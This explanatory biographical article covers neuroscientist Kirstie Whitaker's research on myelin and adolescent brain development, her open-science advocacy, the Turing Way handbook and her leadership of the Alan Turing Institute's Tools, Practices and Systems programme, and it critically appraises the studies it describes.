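# Kirstie Whitaker: from brain imaging to open-science leadership

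## Training in physics and research on the adolescent brain

Kirstie Whitaker is a neuroscientist who became an organiser of open science, the practice of sharing research papers, data, code and methods so that others can check, reuse and take part in the research. She founded The Turing Way, an online handbook on reproducible, ethical and collaborative data science, written openly by a community of contributors. She directed the Tools, Practices and Systems programme at the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. She has been executive director of the Berkeley Institute for Data Science since January 2025, according to the UC OSPO Network's speaker profile *Kirstie Whitaker*.

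Much of open science depends on checking whether results are reproducible and whether they replicate. A result is reproducible if the same data and code produce it again, and it replicates if the same effect appears in new data. Suppose a team scans 100 teenagers and reports that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, is thinner in the older ones. If other researchers run the team's code on the same scans and get the same figure, the result is reproducible. If they scan 100 different teenagers and again find thinner cortex in the older ones, they have replicated it. A reproducible result can easily fail to replicate, because correct code gives the same misleading answer every time it runs on a sample that is unrepresentative by chance. The Turing Way uses this distinction, and Whitaker (2020) showed it in her talk slides as a grid, with same or different data along one side and same or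 different analysis along the other.

### From medical physics to white matter

The website of Whitaker's research group, Whitaker Lab, lists a BSc in physics from the University of Bristol, an MSc in medical physics from the University of British Columbia and a PhD in neuroscience from the University of California, Berkeley, which she finished in 2012. Both graduate degrees dealt with myelin, the fatty sheath that insulates nerve fibres. Anatomists had mapped myelin in post-mortem tissue, but they could not use that tissue to test a person's reasoning or track changes over time. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which pictures the inside of the body with magnetic fields and radio waves, can be used on living children. The scans Whitaker used detect signals from water rather than from myelin itself, so each of her projects relied on an indirect marker.

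At British Columbia, Whitaker used the myelin water fraction as her marker. After a radio pulse, the signal from water in the brain fades. It fades fastest for water trapped between the layers of the myelin sheath, with a time constant under 50 milliseconds, compared with about 80 for water in and around the cells. Recording 32 echoes of the signal and splitting the decay curve into fast and slow parts gives an estimate of the share that comes from myelin. In a 2007 conference abstract, *T2 Relaxation Illustrates Correlation Between Myelin Development and Verbal IQ Scores*, Whitaker, Clarke and MacKay applied this method to the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. They scanned eight boys aged 9 to 12. Movement made three of the scans unusable, so they compared myelin with IQ scores in the other five boys.

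The average myelin water fraction did not correlate with any of the IQ scores, but the number of "highly myelinated" voxels (small blocks of the scanned volume) did. With the cut-off set at a fraction of 0.12, a straight-line relation with this number accounted for 98% of the variation in verbal IQ (r² = 0.98). Whitaker's master's thesis, *Quantifying development* (2010), gives the same correlation as r = 0.990.

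That number deserves little weight. The sample was only five children, and the team tried cut-offs from 0.01 to 0.25 against three IQ scores, a procedure that can produce a striking correlation by chance. Cut-offs close to 0.12 gave similar results, but they count mostly the same voxels. The team presented the finding as a reason to run a larger study. *In Vivo Imaging of Myelin Development in Young Males using T2 Relaxation*, a companion abstract by Whitaker, Clarke and MacKay, reports that four investigators ranked the five boys' myelin maps from least to most developed. Their rankings agreed closely but did not follow the boys' ages. A journal article, *Quantifying development* (Whitaker, Kolind and colleagues, 2008), came next. The thesis is dated 2010, when Whitaker was already well into her doctorate.

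She took that doctorate at Berkeley's Helen Wills Neuroscience Institute on a Fulbright scholarship, supervised by the psychologist Silvia Bunge. She now studied whether differences in the brain's wiring go with differences in how well people think. Her dissertation, *Individual differences in white matter integrity* (Whitaker, 2012), reports four studies of white matter, the bundles of myelinated fibres that connect distant brain regions. All four used diffusion tensor imaging, a form of MRI that is sensitive to the direction in which water moves. Water moves more easily along a fibre than across it, and fractional anisotropy measures how strongly the movement favours one direction. It tends to be high where well-insulated fibres run in parallel.

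Two of the studies drew on a Berkeley project on how reasoning develops, which tested 201 children and adolescents, scanned 156 of them, and scanned 65 a second time. One study followed 33 participants aged 6 to 19. Those whose fractional anisotropy rose most in a tract between the left frontal and left parietal lobes also gained most in reasoning over 18 months, even after allowing for age. The other study compared children at a single point in time. White matter predicted how fast a child processed simple information, and that speed predicted reasoning, with no remaining direct link between white matter and reasoning. These results are consistent with white matter affecting speed and speed affecting reasoning, but data from one time point cannot establish that order.

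The remaining two studies were of adults. In people with grapheme-colour synaesthesia, who see a particular colour with each letter, white matter differed from that of other adults across much of the brain. Within the synaesthetic group, people with less coherent white matter reported more vivid mental imagery. Whitaker and her co-authors attributed the lower coherence to crossing fibres. A low value on this marker, then, need not mean poor insulation. The last study followed young adults through three months of preparation for the Law School Admission Test, an American entrance exam heavy on reasoning. Measures of water movement in their frontal and parietal white matter changed more than in matched controls. Whitaker took this as evidence of cellular reorganisation, although several kinds of tissue change could alter how water moves.

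Of the two adult studies, Bryan Alvarez designed the one on synaesthesia and Allyson Mackey the one on exam training. Whitaker contributed the analysis methods. Each chapter of the dissertation begins with a statement of who did what. "None of my papers have fewer than three authors," she wrote in the acknowledgements, adding that she was proud of it. She continued to co-author papers with the Berkeley group after leaving, including *Fronto-Parietal Network Reconfiguration Supports the Development of Reasoning Ability* (Wendelken, Ferrer and colleagues, 2016).

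### The Neuroscience in Psychiatry Network

In 2012 Whitaker moved to the University of Cambridge's Department of Psychiatry as a postdoctoral researcher under Ed Bullmore in the Brain Mapping Unit. She worked mainly in the Neuroscience in Psychiatry Network, a collaboration between Cambridge and University College London funded by the Wellcome Trust. Most mental illness first appears in the teens or twenties, and the network set out to describe how the healthy brain develops over those years so that researchers could later recognise when development departs from the usual course.

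*Cohort Profile* (2017), by Kiddle, Inkster and colleagues including Whitaker, describes how the network found its volunteers. Doctors' practices and schools gave out nearly 31,000 forms, about 4,200 people returned one, and 2,402 people aged 14 to 24 completed the first questionnaires. Of these, 318 joined a group for brain scans, and 234 returned for a second assessment, typically 15 months later. The study used an accelerated longitudinal design, in which researchers recruit several neighbouring age groups at once, follow each for a year or two, and combine the results into one curve, so they don't have to wait ten years for the 14-year-olds to turn 24. The volunteers resembled young people in England and Wales fairly well, though their parents had more qualifications than average and the poorest tenth of neighbourhoods was underrepresented.

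### The 2016 study of 297 young people

The network's best-known result from Whitaker's time there uses only the first round of scans. MRI studies had already established that the cortex gets thinner during adolescence, but not why. One explanation is pruning, in which the brain removes or remodels synapses, the contacts between nerve cells. The alternative is that fibres inside the cortex gain myelin, which makes the cortex look thinner on a scan although nothing has disappeared. In *Adolescence is associated with genomically patterned consolidation of the hubs* (*PNAS*, 2016), Whitaker, Vértes and colleagues tested whether thinning and myelination go together, and whether both are concentrated in the best-connected parts of the brain.

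They scanned 300 volunteers, 60 in each of five age bands, and dropped three whose movement had spoiled the images. Software divided each person's cortex into 308 patches of about 500 square millimetres. In every patch the team measured thickness in millimetres and magnetization transfer, an MRI signal that rises with the amount of myelin. They then fitted a straight line through all the participants' values for each patch:

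thickness = thickness at 14 + yearly change × (age − 14)

and did the same for magnetization transfer. Each patch of cortex thus had a starting level and a rate of change for both measures.

The analysis began with a discovery cohort of 100 people. On average the cortex thinned by 0.011 millimetres a year, well below the figure of about 0.05 that the paper cites from earlier work on adolescents. Thickness fell with age in 289 of the 308 patches, but the fall was statistically significant in only 79 after the team corrected for testing so many. Magnetization transfer rose with age, most steeply about 70 per cent of the way down through the cortex, roughly at the depth of the large cells that send fibres to other regions. Both changes were fastest in association cortex, which supports reasoning and other complex thought and had less myelin at 14 than the areas for sensation and movement.

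Patches that thinned faster also gained myelin signal faster (r² = 0.22). This only partly supports the myelination account, because the change in myelin signal did not explain all of the thinning. Whitaker and colleagues concluded that myelination is "necessary but not sufficient" for cortical shrinkage. It would be safer to say that myelination contributes to shrinkage, because a statistical analysis of people scanned once cannot show that it is necessary.

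The team then ran the same analysis on a validation cohort of 197 other volunteers and found the same pattern. This is replication in the sense given above, and it means the pattern is unlikely to be a fluke of sampling. But both cohorts came from a single project and shared its recruitment, scanners and software, so a bias in any of those would show up in both. The team also put the de-identified data and the analysis code in a public repository, which allowed outsiders to check reproducibility.

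To study connections, Whitaker and her colleagues pooled data from all 297 people and built a network. For every pair of patches, they tested whether people with thicker cortex in one also tended to have thicker cortex in the other, and they kept the strongest tenth of these correlations as links. A hub is a patch with many links, or one that lies only a few steps from the rest of the network. The links are statistical and do not trace nerve fibres, although researchers commonly use such networks as a stand-in for anatomical wiring. Hubs lay mostly in frontal and parietal association cortex, and they changed faster than other patches. The number of links accounted for 14 per cent of the variation between patches in thinning and 7 per cent of the variation in myelin gain. The myelin figure is smaller but is more independent evidence, because the network and the thinning rates both come from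 the same thickness measurements.

In the last step, Whitaker and her colleagues looked at genes. Measuring how active a gene is in the brain requires brain tissue, so they used a public atlas from the Allen Institute for Brain Science, with readings for 20,737 genes across six donated adult brains. They applied partial least squares, a method that finds weighted mixtures of genes whose activity across the cortex best matches the MRI maps. Two mixtures together accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in the MRI measures. One matched the state of the cortex at age 14, while the other matched its change from 14 to 24 and was also more active in hubs. Major contributors to this second mixture included genes with a role in synapses, genes typical of oligodendrocytes, the cells that make myelin, and genes that earlier work had tied to the risk of schizophrenia. Partly because of the synapse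 genes, the researchers kept pruning as a possible explanation and suggested that synaptic remodelling and myelination happen together.

This genetic step is the most indirect part of the paper. The donors' average age was about 43, and none was a volunteer in the study. The researchers tested the match by shuffling the MRI values 1,000 times and counting how often the shuffled values matched as well as the real ones. But neighbouring patches of cortex have similar gene activity and MRI signals. Plain shuffling ignores this, so the test can make a match look more unusual than it is.

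The paper drew attention outside neuroscience. Neuroscience News' *Changes in Teen Brain Structure Provide Clues* presented myelin inside the cortex as the discovery, although the paper cites earlier MRI maps of it. The new findings were the pace of myelination in adolescence and its link to hubs. *Foreign Policy* magazine named Whitaker a Global Thinker for 2016 together with Petra Vértes, who had contributed equally to the paper.

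Coverage also dwelt on mental illness. PsyPost carried a comparison of brain hubs to international airports, in which disturbing a hub's development would disrupt the brain much as trouble at Heathrow disrupts air travel. The study had no data that could test this. Its volunteers were healthy, and Whitaker and colleagues state that they present no evidence of abnormal hub development in people at risk of schizophrenia. They found that the regions where the cortex changes overlap with those where certain risk genes are active, and offered the connection as a hypothesis. The wider cohort could not settle the question soon either, because its members had yet to live through the main years of risk, as Kiddle and colleagues point out.

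### What repeat scans added

The authors also acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the 2016 analysis includes each person only once. A line fitted across 297 people of different ages shows how 24-year-olds differ from 14-year-olds on average, but not whether some individuals changed a great deal and others hardly at all. It would also pick up any difference between the age groups that was unrelated to growing older. Only repeat scans of the same people can separate these things.

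The network had such scans, and later papers used them. Whitaker co-authored *Shifts in myeloarchitecture characterise adolescent development of cortical gradients* (Paquola, Bethlehem and colleagues, 2019), which used the myelin marker again and found that association cortex becomes more distinct from other areas in its myelin over adolescence.

Váša, Romero-Garcia and colleagues, again including Whitaker, studied brain activity rather than structure in *Conservative and disruptive modes of adolescent change in human brain functional connectivity* (2020). They used 520 functional MRI scans from 298 people aged 14 to 26, each scanned one to three times. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, and two regions count as connected when their activity rises and falls together. For each region, the team compared the strength of its connections at age 14 with how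 those connections changed by 26. In areas for sensation and movement, strong connections grew stronger, a pattern the team called "conservative". Association cortex and structures deep in the brain mostly showed a "disruptive" pattern, in which weak connections strengthened and strong ones weakened.

The disruptive regions tended to be those that had thinned fastest in the 2016 data, but the correlation was weak, at 0.16. A stricter test that allows for the resemblance between neighbouring patches raised the p-value from 0.005 to 0.036, so the result remained significant, but by a much smaller margin. The researchers also repeated the main analysis with a single scan per person and got the same overall pattern. This suggests that the pattern is robust, but also means that it does not depend on observing change within individuals.

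A third study, *An expanding manifold in transmodal regions characterizes adolescent reconfiguration* (Park, Bethlehem and colleagues, 2021), lists Whitaker as an author as a member of the network. It used only people with two scans, 208 volunteers scanned about 11 months apart. The researchers traced white-matter connections and condensed each person's wiring into three dimensions, so that regions with similar connections lie close together. Over time, regions moved outwards from the centre of this space, most of all in association cortex. The researchers interpreted this movement as the wiring of these areas becoming more distinct from that of the rest of the brain. Because each person's scans covered only about 11 months, the full curve from 14 to 26 still comes from combining data from many people.

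*MRI signatures of cortical microstructure in human development* also supports the myelin account, using a different kind of scan. Its MRI scanner had unusually strong magnetic gradients, which can help to distinguish the signal of cell bodies from that of fibres and other thin branches of cells. In typically developing young people, the share of the signal from fibres and branches rose with age. In separate post-mortem data, the genes that became more active through adolescence were especially common in oligodendrocytes and in neurons of the two deepest layers of the cortex, close to the depth where Whitaker and colleagues had seen the myelin signal rise fastest.

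## Mozilla fellowship and the case for open science

Whitaker was new to sharing code when she put the code for her 2016 brain study on GitHub, a website where people share and jointly edit software. She had written code for years without ever taking an official class, even during her physics degree or her master's. "I always assumed that my code was rubbish and everyone else's was amazing," Whitaker wrote in *Introducing the 2016 Mozilla Science Fellows*. She put this down to imposter syndrome. Mentors at the Mozilla Science Lab, a programme for researchers run by the organisation behind the Firefox browser, helped convince her that her code was good enough to publish because it worked and other people could use it.

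She already had a practical reason to like open-source software. Researchers can analyze brain scans with many statistical methods, and free tools had let her try them and see exactly what each one did. "I'm a better scientist for being able to see under the hood," she told Opensource.com in *A tool to help you find your next STEM role model*.

### The Berlin workshop and STEMM Role Models

In February 2016 Mozilla invited her to its first Working Open Workshop, in Berlin. In *Mozilla StoryEngine Interview* (2017), another participant remembered joining about 30 others there after failing to win one of Mozilla's first science fellowships. The participant recalled being interested in coding and reproducibility but knowing little about open source.

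Whitaker arrived with an idea from a mentoring day she had just attended for finalists of the Rosalind Franklin Appathon, a competition for phone apps to support women in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine (STEMM). Her team's entry, STEMM Role Models, later won the runner-up prize. It addressed a problem the team had seen at first hand: conference organisers invite women to speak less often than men, even allowing for the smaller number of women in senior posts. Erin Rich, one of the four founders, had once spent many hours emailing men in her field to ask for the names of women while trying to organise a gender-balanced symposium.

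A searchable database would replace those emails. Organisers could search by topic for speakers' contact details, publications and recorded talks, according to Mozilla's *The STEMM Role Models app helps you find diverse speakers* (2016). The database would also cover other underrepresented groups, including people of colour, disabled people and those with caring responsibilities. Anyone could add a colleague, because the team believed that women promote themselves less than men do. Testimonials from people who had heard a speaker would help organisers choose.

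By the end of the three days in Berlin, Whitaker had an online code repository, a guide for contributors, a roadmap and a business plan. But shortly before a volunteer coding sprint in June 2016, the team still had no prototype or funding, only a website and some sketches of the pages, and all four founders had full-time jobs. No working version seems to have reached conference organisers. Whitaker learned how to manage volunteers with very different skills, and she later credited the project with teaching her leadership and communication skills she hadn't known she was missing.

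### The fellowship's three goals

Whitaker applied for a Mozilla fellowship that July and afterwards published her answers for others to reuse, as she explains in *Mozilla Fellows for Science Application 2016*. Mozilla chose four fellows from 483 submissions, according to the James Hutton Institute's *Mozilla Science Fellowship Application 2016* (2017). Whitaker set herself three goals for the ten-month fellowship: to release the MRI data of the Neuroscience in Psychiatry Network, to turn her code into a proper software package, and to bring ten people into the Mozilla Science Lab community as active members.

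The data took much longer than ten months. In November 2017 Kiddle and colleagues described a system in which researchers emailed a request and the network's investigators reviewed it. Datasets behind individual papers were to be available online. The network still hoped for full public release, and was consulting participants, ethicists and lawyers about how openly it could share the data. According to a later report, *Cohort Profile Update*, researchers can request and download the anonymised data collected before the pandemic through the network's portal. That dataset includes the MRI group. Whitaker had wanted the scans released "for everyone to use", and access on request falls somewhat short of that. There was good reason for caution, because the volunteers had agreed to share de-identified data with other researchers, not to make it public.

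The code goal has a clearer outcome. Whitaker's scripts became scona, a Python package that builds the kind of network used in the 2016 study. Whitaker Lab's *scona* credits much of this work to Isla Staden, who won a Mozilla mini-grant in 2017 to turn the original code into a documented and tested package. The package has a tutorial, but its reference manual, Whitaker Lab's *scona package*, is unfinished, with only the word "FILL" under the heading "Simple example".

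It is unclear whether ten people joined, as neither Whitaker nor Mozilla appears to have published a total. Staden would presumably count as one recruit. Mozilla's *Mentors for Round 3* shows that Whitaker did become a mentor in Mozilla's training for leaders of open projects.

She did the same work in her own field, chairing the open-science group of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping (OHBM), a society of brain-imaging researchers, in 2019–20. The group runs two events around the society's annual conference. The Open Science Room, which began in 2016, hosts discussions alongside the main programme, according to *Proceedings of the OHBM Open Science Room 2024*. The Brainhack is a hackathon held before the conference. Participants move freely between projects, unlike at many hackathons, where teams compete, according to *Proceedings of the OHBM Brainhack 2022*. In June 2020 the group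 held the Brainhack online worldwide for the first time, with three regional hubs so that everyone could take part during reasonable hours. OHBM (2020) announced that the group also offered 50 grants of $100 to help people set up for online conferencing.

### Her argument for openness

Whitaker's case for open science starts with incentives. "At the moment, scientists are rewarded for keeping secrets," she told Opensource.com. Funders give grants to scientists who look better than their rivals, and work carries more prestige when only one group is doing it. She believes journals favour striking results over careful ones.

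She argued that this does two kinds of damage. First, errors survive. Brain-imaging studies are expensive and noisy, and many, like her own early study of five boys, have too few participants to detect an effect reliably. If researchers keep their data and code to themselves, nobody else can find their mistakes, and others build on them. Slides from a talk by Whitaker (2023) list wasted time and unreproducible work among her personal experiences, along with the "file drawer effect", the tendency of disappointing results to go unpublished. Second, data goes unused. Her network had spent four years and a few million pounds on its scans, and its members did not have time to pursue even their own ideas.

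She claimed that sharing would address both problems. Other groups could check a finding in their own volunteers, try new methods on existing scans and catch errors in the analysis. The 2016 study was a good example of reuse from her own work, because its genetic part would have been impossible without the Allen Institute's free atlas.

The argument is weaker on errors, because sharing an analysis lets people check it but doesn't make it a good one. In *Trust in data* (2026), the psychologist Dorothy Bishop examined a 2020 paper on whether the US National Institutes of Health fund novel research. Jay Bhattacharya, who now directs that agency, wrote the paper with a colleague. They measured how new an article's ideas were by finding when its words first appeared in the medical literature, and they shared their data and code. Bishop found that, for one article on sexual partnerships among crack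 smokers, the method counted eight words and phrases as 22 separate contributions, because it multiplied them by the categories of both the idea and the journal. The terms "crack" and "cocaine" were missing from the database. Anyone who ran the code could reproduce the published figures and still have no reason to trust the conclusion. In fairness to Whitaker, Bishop could find these problems only because the data were public.

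Whitaker concluded from these premises that science should reward "rigour rather than novelty". She argued that researchers should publish null results and preregister their analyses, recording the plan before seeing the results. Journals should at least give reviewers the raw data, the code and instructions for recreating the figures. She also argued that universities and funders should do more for the people who build and document the tools.

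Each of these demands has met resistance. In an interview that OHBM published before its 2024 conference, Nils Muhlert, then chair of the open-science group, recalled senior academics complaining that preregistration put science "in chains" and would make them miss chance discoveries. Reformers answered that researchers could still report such discoveries if they labelled them as unplanned. Cameron Craddock, the group's first chair, raised the harder question of who pays. He had once told a young researcher that a career in open science was easy because it had worked out for him, and a colleague asked whether there were enough jobs for everyone. By then, Whitaker's own answer had become much more radical than the 2016 argument that institutions should reward different work, which left the rest of the system as it was. She called insecure, short-term employment the biggest obstacle and described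 open research as "anti-capitalist".

### Do researchers who share data get more citations?

Whitaker worked with Colavizza, Hrynaszkiewicz and colleagues (2019) to test whether articles that share their data are cited more, in *The citation advantage of linking publications to research data*. They collected 531,889 articles from two open-access publishers, PLOS and BMC, which had both begun to require a data availability statement saying where readers can find the data. A computer program sorted the statements into four types: data not available, available on request, included with the paper, or stored in an online repository with a link. The team labelled 380 statements by hand, using 304 to train the program and 76 to test it. The program classified 99 per cent of the test statements correctly, but only seven of the 76 linked to a repository, and it missed one of those.

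The researchers then counted citations in the first three years after publication, which restricted this part of the study to 367,836 articles published up to 2015. They fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates the contribution of each factor while holding the others fixed:

ln(citations + 1) = type of statement + number of authors + number of references + date + authors' previous citation record + field + publisher and its policy

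The logarithm keeps a few very highly cited papers from dominating the result. Articles with a repository link had up to 25.36 per cent more citations than the average for the full collection, which was 1.13 per article. Compared with the average for the articles analysed, 1.26, the advantage is 22.65 per cent. Both percentages amount to about 0.29 of a citation over three years. Real totals would be higher, because the team counted only citations from an open collection, which held about 18 per cent as many citations for one large journal as a commercial database did.

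When the model also controlled for differences between journals, the repository link was the only type of statement still associated with more citations. An earlier study, *The data sharing advantage in astrophysics* (2015), gives a similar figure of 20 per cent, but notes that subjects that naturally link to data might attract more citations anyway.

None of this proves that sharing data increases citations. Colavizza and colleagues suggest that shared data make a paper more credible and encourage reuse, but they also note that authors may take more trouble over their better papers and that successful groups have more resources for sharing. Their figures make these alternative explanations plausible. Before BMC's main group of journals required statements, only 6 per cent of articles included one, and two thirds of those linked to a repository. These authors had volunteered and may well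 have differed from their colleagues in other ways. The model also adjusts only roughly for reputation, since it relies on citations within the same incomplete collection.

The team also did not open the repositories to see what was in them. A company within Springer Nature, which owns BMC, provided part of the funding, and one author worked for Springer Nature during the research and later for PLOS. Whitaker and Staden had a different kind of interest, as advocates of sharing. The team published its data and code, so sceptics can rerun the analysis.

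The study's figures on publishers' rules are easier to interpret. The rules made data statements common. By 2018 about nine in ten articles at both publishers carried one, but in 2017 and 2018 only 20.8 per cent of those at PLOS and 12.2 per cent at BMC linked to a repository. More than a third of all PLOS statements consisted of the same stock sentence.

### "#bropenscience is broken science"

In her early interviews, Whitaker already promoted openness while worrying about who felt welcome. She said in 2016 that open-source communities could seem "very stereotypically masculine" and that newcomers had to get past a lot of jargon. She later developed this concern into a criticism of her own movement in *#bropenscience is broken science* (Whitaker and Guest, 2020), written with Olivia Guest, who builds computer models of the mind. The article appeared in *The Psychologist*, the magazine of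 the British Psychological Society (BPS).

Guest had coined the word, which joins "bro" to "open science", in a tweet in June 2017, after talking with other women in open science about aggressive behaviour online. Whitaker and Guest describe a bro as someone condescending and overbearing who cannot accept that other people work under different conditions, and who may derail a discussion with insincere questions. They define bros by behaviour and state that "not all men are bros, and not all bros are men", but add that bros are more likely to belong to dominant social groups.

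Whitaker and Guest accuse reformers of excluding people as well as being rude. Learning new methods takes time and institutional support, which only some researchers have. If those researchers then treat their own practices as the standard and scold everyone else, open science becomes another closed group whose members share slightly more with each other. Informal groups make this worse, because members tend to recruit people like themselves and outsiders cannot see how the groups make decisions. Whitaker and Guest prefer the researcher Christina Bergmann's image of open science as a buffet, where people take what they can manage and return for more later. Their practical advice includes using microphones at meetings and holding conferences in places where more people can get visas.

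The article's central claim is that "there is no open science if science is not open to all," because the founders of open access, open data and open-source software wanted research and technology to be transparent and fair, and a movement that excludes people defeats that purpose. This is only partly convincing as history, since the article's own timeline traces preregistration to an American law on food and drugs and links it with transparency rather than equality. The claim is stronger as a proposal about what openness ought to achieve. The article is an opinion piece, and although it cites research on the narrow membership of open science, it offers no measurements of how often the behaviour it criticises occurs.

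Some of the main objections are older than Whitaker and Guest's article. In 2016 the psychologist Susan Fiske complained of "mob rule" by online critics, and Yarkoni (2016) rejected the complaint in *There is no “tone” problem in psychology*. When one commenter in the same dispute said that the attackers were men and their targets women, BPS's *Tone deaf?* responded that there were numerous counter-examples on both sides. Defining bros by behaviour avoids part of that objection, though the word still suggests men. *Letter in the Chronicle* summarises a reply by other reformers, Chartier, Kline and colleagues, to an article that had accused the movement of "burning things to the ground"; they disputed this picture and saw mainly cooperative and constructive projects. Their reply does not directly contradict Whitaker and Guest, because a mostly cooperative movement can still drive some people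 away.

A case from the following year shows how that might happen. An anonymous PhD student described it in the University of Sussex's *It’s 2021… and we are still dealing with misogyny* (2021). A group of early-career women published a study of whether women who dress lightly on cold nights out feel the cold, and shared their data. Critics on Twitter, nearly all men, mocked the paper for days, and some reanalysed the data after putting back cases that the researchers had openly excluded. Supporters eventually outnumbered the critics.

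The student saw this as punishment for transparency, but objected to the public reanalysis as well as the insults. This exposes a conflict within Whitaker's thinking, because her argument for sharing depends on strangers looking for mistakes, including those of junior researchers. A code of conduct that forbids mockery but allows reanalysis seems the most workable way to keep both parts of her thinking. One reader agreed with nearly all of the post but objected to its use of "Karen" for women who had joined in, because people use that label to silence women.

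### What openness is for

Disputes like these are hard to settle partly because "open science" covers so much. Yarkoni complains in *I hate open science* that the term has become too ambiguous to be useful, since answering one student's question about it meant going through several definitions. Whitaker has accepted the ambiguity and tried to give the different meanings a common purpose. Whitaker (2021) told an audience in Edinburgh that there are "many different definitions", but that all of them should build on equity, diversity and inclusion. She returned to the question in 2025 with a talk that the UC OSPO Network lists as "Open S#####? Understanding What is Meant by 'Open'".

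Others see a different purpose for open science. In *Revisiting Open Science in the Age of AI*, Strasser (2026) looks back on a long career in the field and admits to having been "a bit fanatical". She quotes Casey Greene's criticism of an approach that is "open first, science second", and agrees with him that openness is a way to reach rigour, which is the goal. Whitaker, who wanted rewards for rigour in 2016, could have agreed with that at the time. Whitaker and Greene both treat openness as a means, but they disagree about how to decide whether to share when sharing is difficult. Greene and Strasser would ask whether it makes the research more trustworthy, while Whitaker and Guest would also ask who bears the burden.

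Strasser describes one such drawback that hardly came up in the earlier debate: AI systems may collect and recombine open data before the researchers who gathered it can publish their own analyses. That gives researchers a new reason to keep their data secret, and small teams that need years to analyze their data would lose the most.

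## Directing Tools, Practices and Systems, and the move to Berkeley

In 2016 Whitaker wanted universities and funders to do more for the people who build and document research tools. At the Alan Turing Institute, she was able to hire some of them. The institute was founded in 2015 and is based in the British Library in London. Research councils, founder members and partner universities fund it, according to OpenUK's *Case study* (2021).

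By 2019 Whitaker was a research fellow at the institute and still a senior research associate in psychiatry at Cambridge. Her speaker profile from that time for PyData, a series of data analysis conferences, also lists her as lead developer of The Turing Way. The Tools, Practices and Systems programme (TPS) began the same year. James Hetherington, the institute's director of research engineering, led it before her (Living with Machines, *Introducing… James Hetherington*). Whitaker took over between 2019 and 2021, though the exact date is unclear. *KQ Labs Turing Intro 2021* (Sharan, 2021) names her as programme director, and she still used that title in May 2024 in *Delivering on open and responsible AI with The Turing Way* (Whitaker, 2024).

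Both the handbook and the programme started with money from AI for Science and Government, a £38.8 million scheme supported by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. The Turing Way received only part of that sum.

### How The Turing Way works

In *Organisational Adoption of Open and Responsible AI*, a Turing Way case study written after 2023, Whitaker says she drew on her own experience of wasteful research and on "how lonely my colleagues and I felt" while teaching themselves programming, data management and statistics. When she demonstrated The Turing Way at a workshop in April 2019, her slides listed seven reasons why researchers don't make their work reproducible. It takes time and extra skills, for instance, and doesn't count towards promotion. Researchers who share their code may also face higher standards than those who don't, and may have to help strangers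 use it.

The first chapters were to cover the missing skills: version control (keeping a record of every change to a file), managing data, testing code and recording which software an analysis ran on. Teaching researchers these skills through a handbook does not change who gets promoted.

Volunteers write the book on GitHub. *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (Ding, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) describes how people find the project, join it and begin to contribute. Suppose a hospital statistician notices that the chapter on version control has no warning about accidentally uploading patient records. She might spend a few weeks reading the project's Slack channel without posting, which community leaders regard as a normal way to start. Then she opens an "issue", a public note on GitHub that describes the gap, and someone suggests where the warning could go.

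At a Collaboration Café, one of the project's regular online co-working sessions, an experienced member shows her how to copy the chapter, add two paragraphs and submit them as a "pull request", a proposal to change the text. GitHub displays the old and new versions together, and anyone can comment. A reviewer asks her to explain one term more plainly. After she does, a maintainer accepts the change, her paragraphs appear in the online book, and the project credits her as a contributor. The discussion stays public, so later readers can see why the warning is there.

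GitHub can also be a barrier, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. Newcomers may find it hard to use, and their first contributions often depend on help from a longer-standing member. The project offers more of that help at its "Book Dash" events, where participants spend a day or more writing and reviewing chapters together. Early events took place in person or with some people joining remotely, but most of the 2026 event was to take place online, in sessions spread across time zones. The Turing Way offered newcomers to that event a GitHub training session and an introduction to how a Book Dash works.

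In January 2023 Ding and colleagues counted over 400 volunteer authors of The Turing Way and five guides, on reproducible research, project design, communication, collaboration and ethical research. The later case study adds a sixth guide, on community, and reports more than 450 contributors, 350 chapters and other resources, and 7,000 visitors a month. The project held its sixth Book Dash in late 2021 and its eleventh in June 2024, according to its *Book Dash Events Next Week* (2024).

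For 2025, The Turing Way reported 85,000 new users and 10,000 returning ones. The largest group came from the United States (20,000), followed by China (12,000) and the United Kingdom (9,200). New users averaged about 7,000 a month, so readership may not have grown much since the case study, although the two counts are not strictly comparable. The low number of returning users suggests that most people look something up and leave, which is a reasonable way to use a handbook, and that the readership is much larger than the community.

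### Paying for the work that papers leave out

TPS took on a problem with research careers. Universities mostly promote researchers for papers and grants, but someone who maintains a widely used program, answers users' questions or runs the meetings where teams agree on a common data format may publish few papers and win few grants, even if many papers depend on that work. PyData's 2021 profile of Whitaker describes TPS's mission as investing in the people who sustain the open infrastructure for data science.

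OpenUK's case study includes a good example, Raphtory, the institute's open-source software for studying how networks change over time. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, working with a legal data company, wanted to trace how judges around the world use foreign case law, using documents spanning more than 400 years. Raphtory was already free and public, but the firm's staff could not at first install it or get it to run, and they needed a developer with time to reply. They worked with the developers on GitHub to fix the bugs, and the firm's data scientists later contributed code of their own.

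Hetherington had already helped create one profession of this kind. He was the founding head of the UK's first university group of research software engineers, at University College London, and co-founded the engineers' professional society. In *Professionalising Community Management Roles in Interdisciplinary Research Projects*, Sharan, Karoune and colleagues (2024) set out to do the same for community managers. They borrowed the word "research" in "research community manager" from "research software engineer". Whitaker was the paper's senior author.

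A research community manager sets up the tools a project shares, runs its meetings and training, and makes sure contributors get credit and a say in decisions. The institute hired its first in 2019, for The Turing Way, and created 12 full-time posts from 2021. TPS also housed research application managers, whose role was modelled on that of product managers in technology companies. Their job is to make sure research outputs meet users' needs as well as being openly available, according to London Tech Week's *Dr Aida Mehonic*.

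The community managers worked day to day on a research project, but their line management and training came from a central team, whose leaders reported to Whitaker. This let the community managers pass on what they learned while a project was still running. In its 2023 strategy, the institute listed them as a "core capability", along with its software engineers, application managers and data wranglers, who specialise in preparing data.

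Sharan and colleagues propose that other institutions set up teams like this one, with proper recognition and a career path. They also provide a list of skills for the job and a grid for judging how far a community has developed. One side of the grid has six levels of participation, from telling people about a project (level 1) to handing over power to them (level 6). The other side has six stages of building a community, from starting it to sustaining it or closing it down. A manager uses a project's position on the grid to decide what to do next. A seminar series might stay at level 1 permanently, while an open-source project that wants volunteers to take over its development has to move to higher levels.

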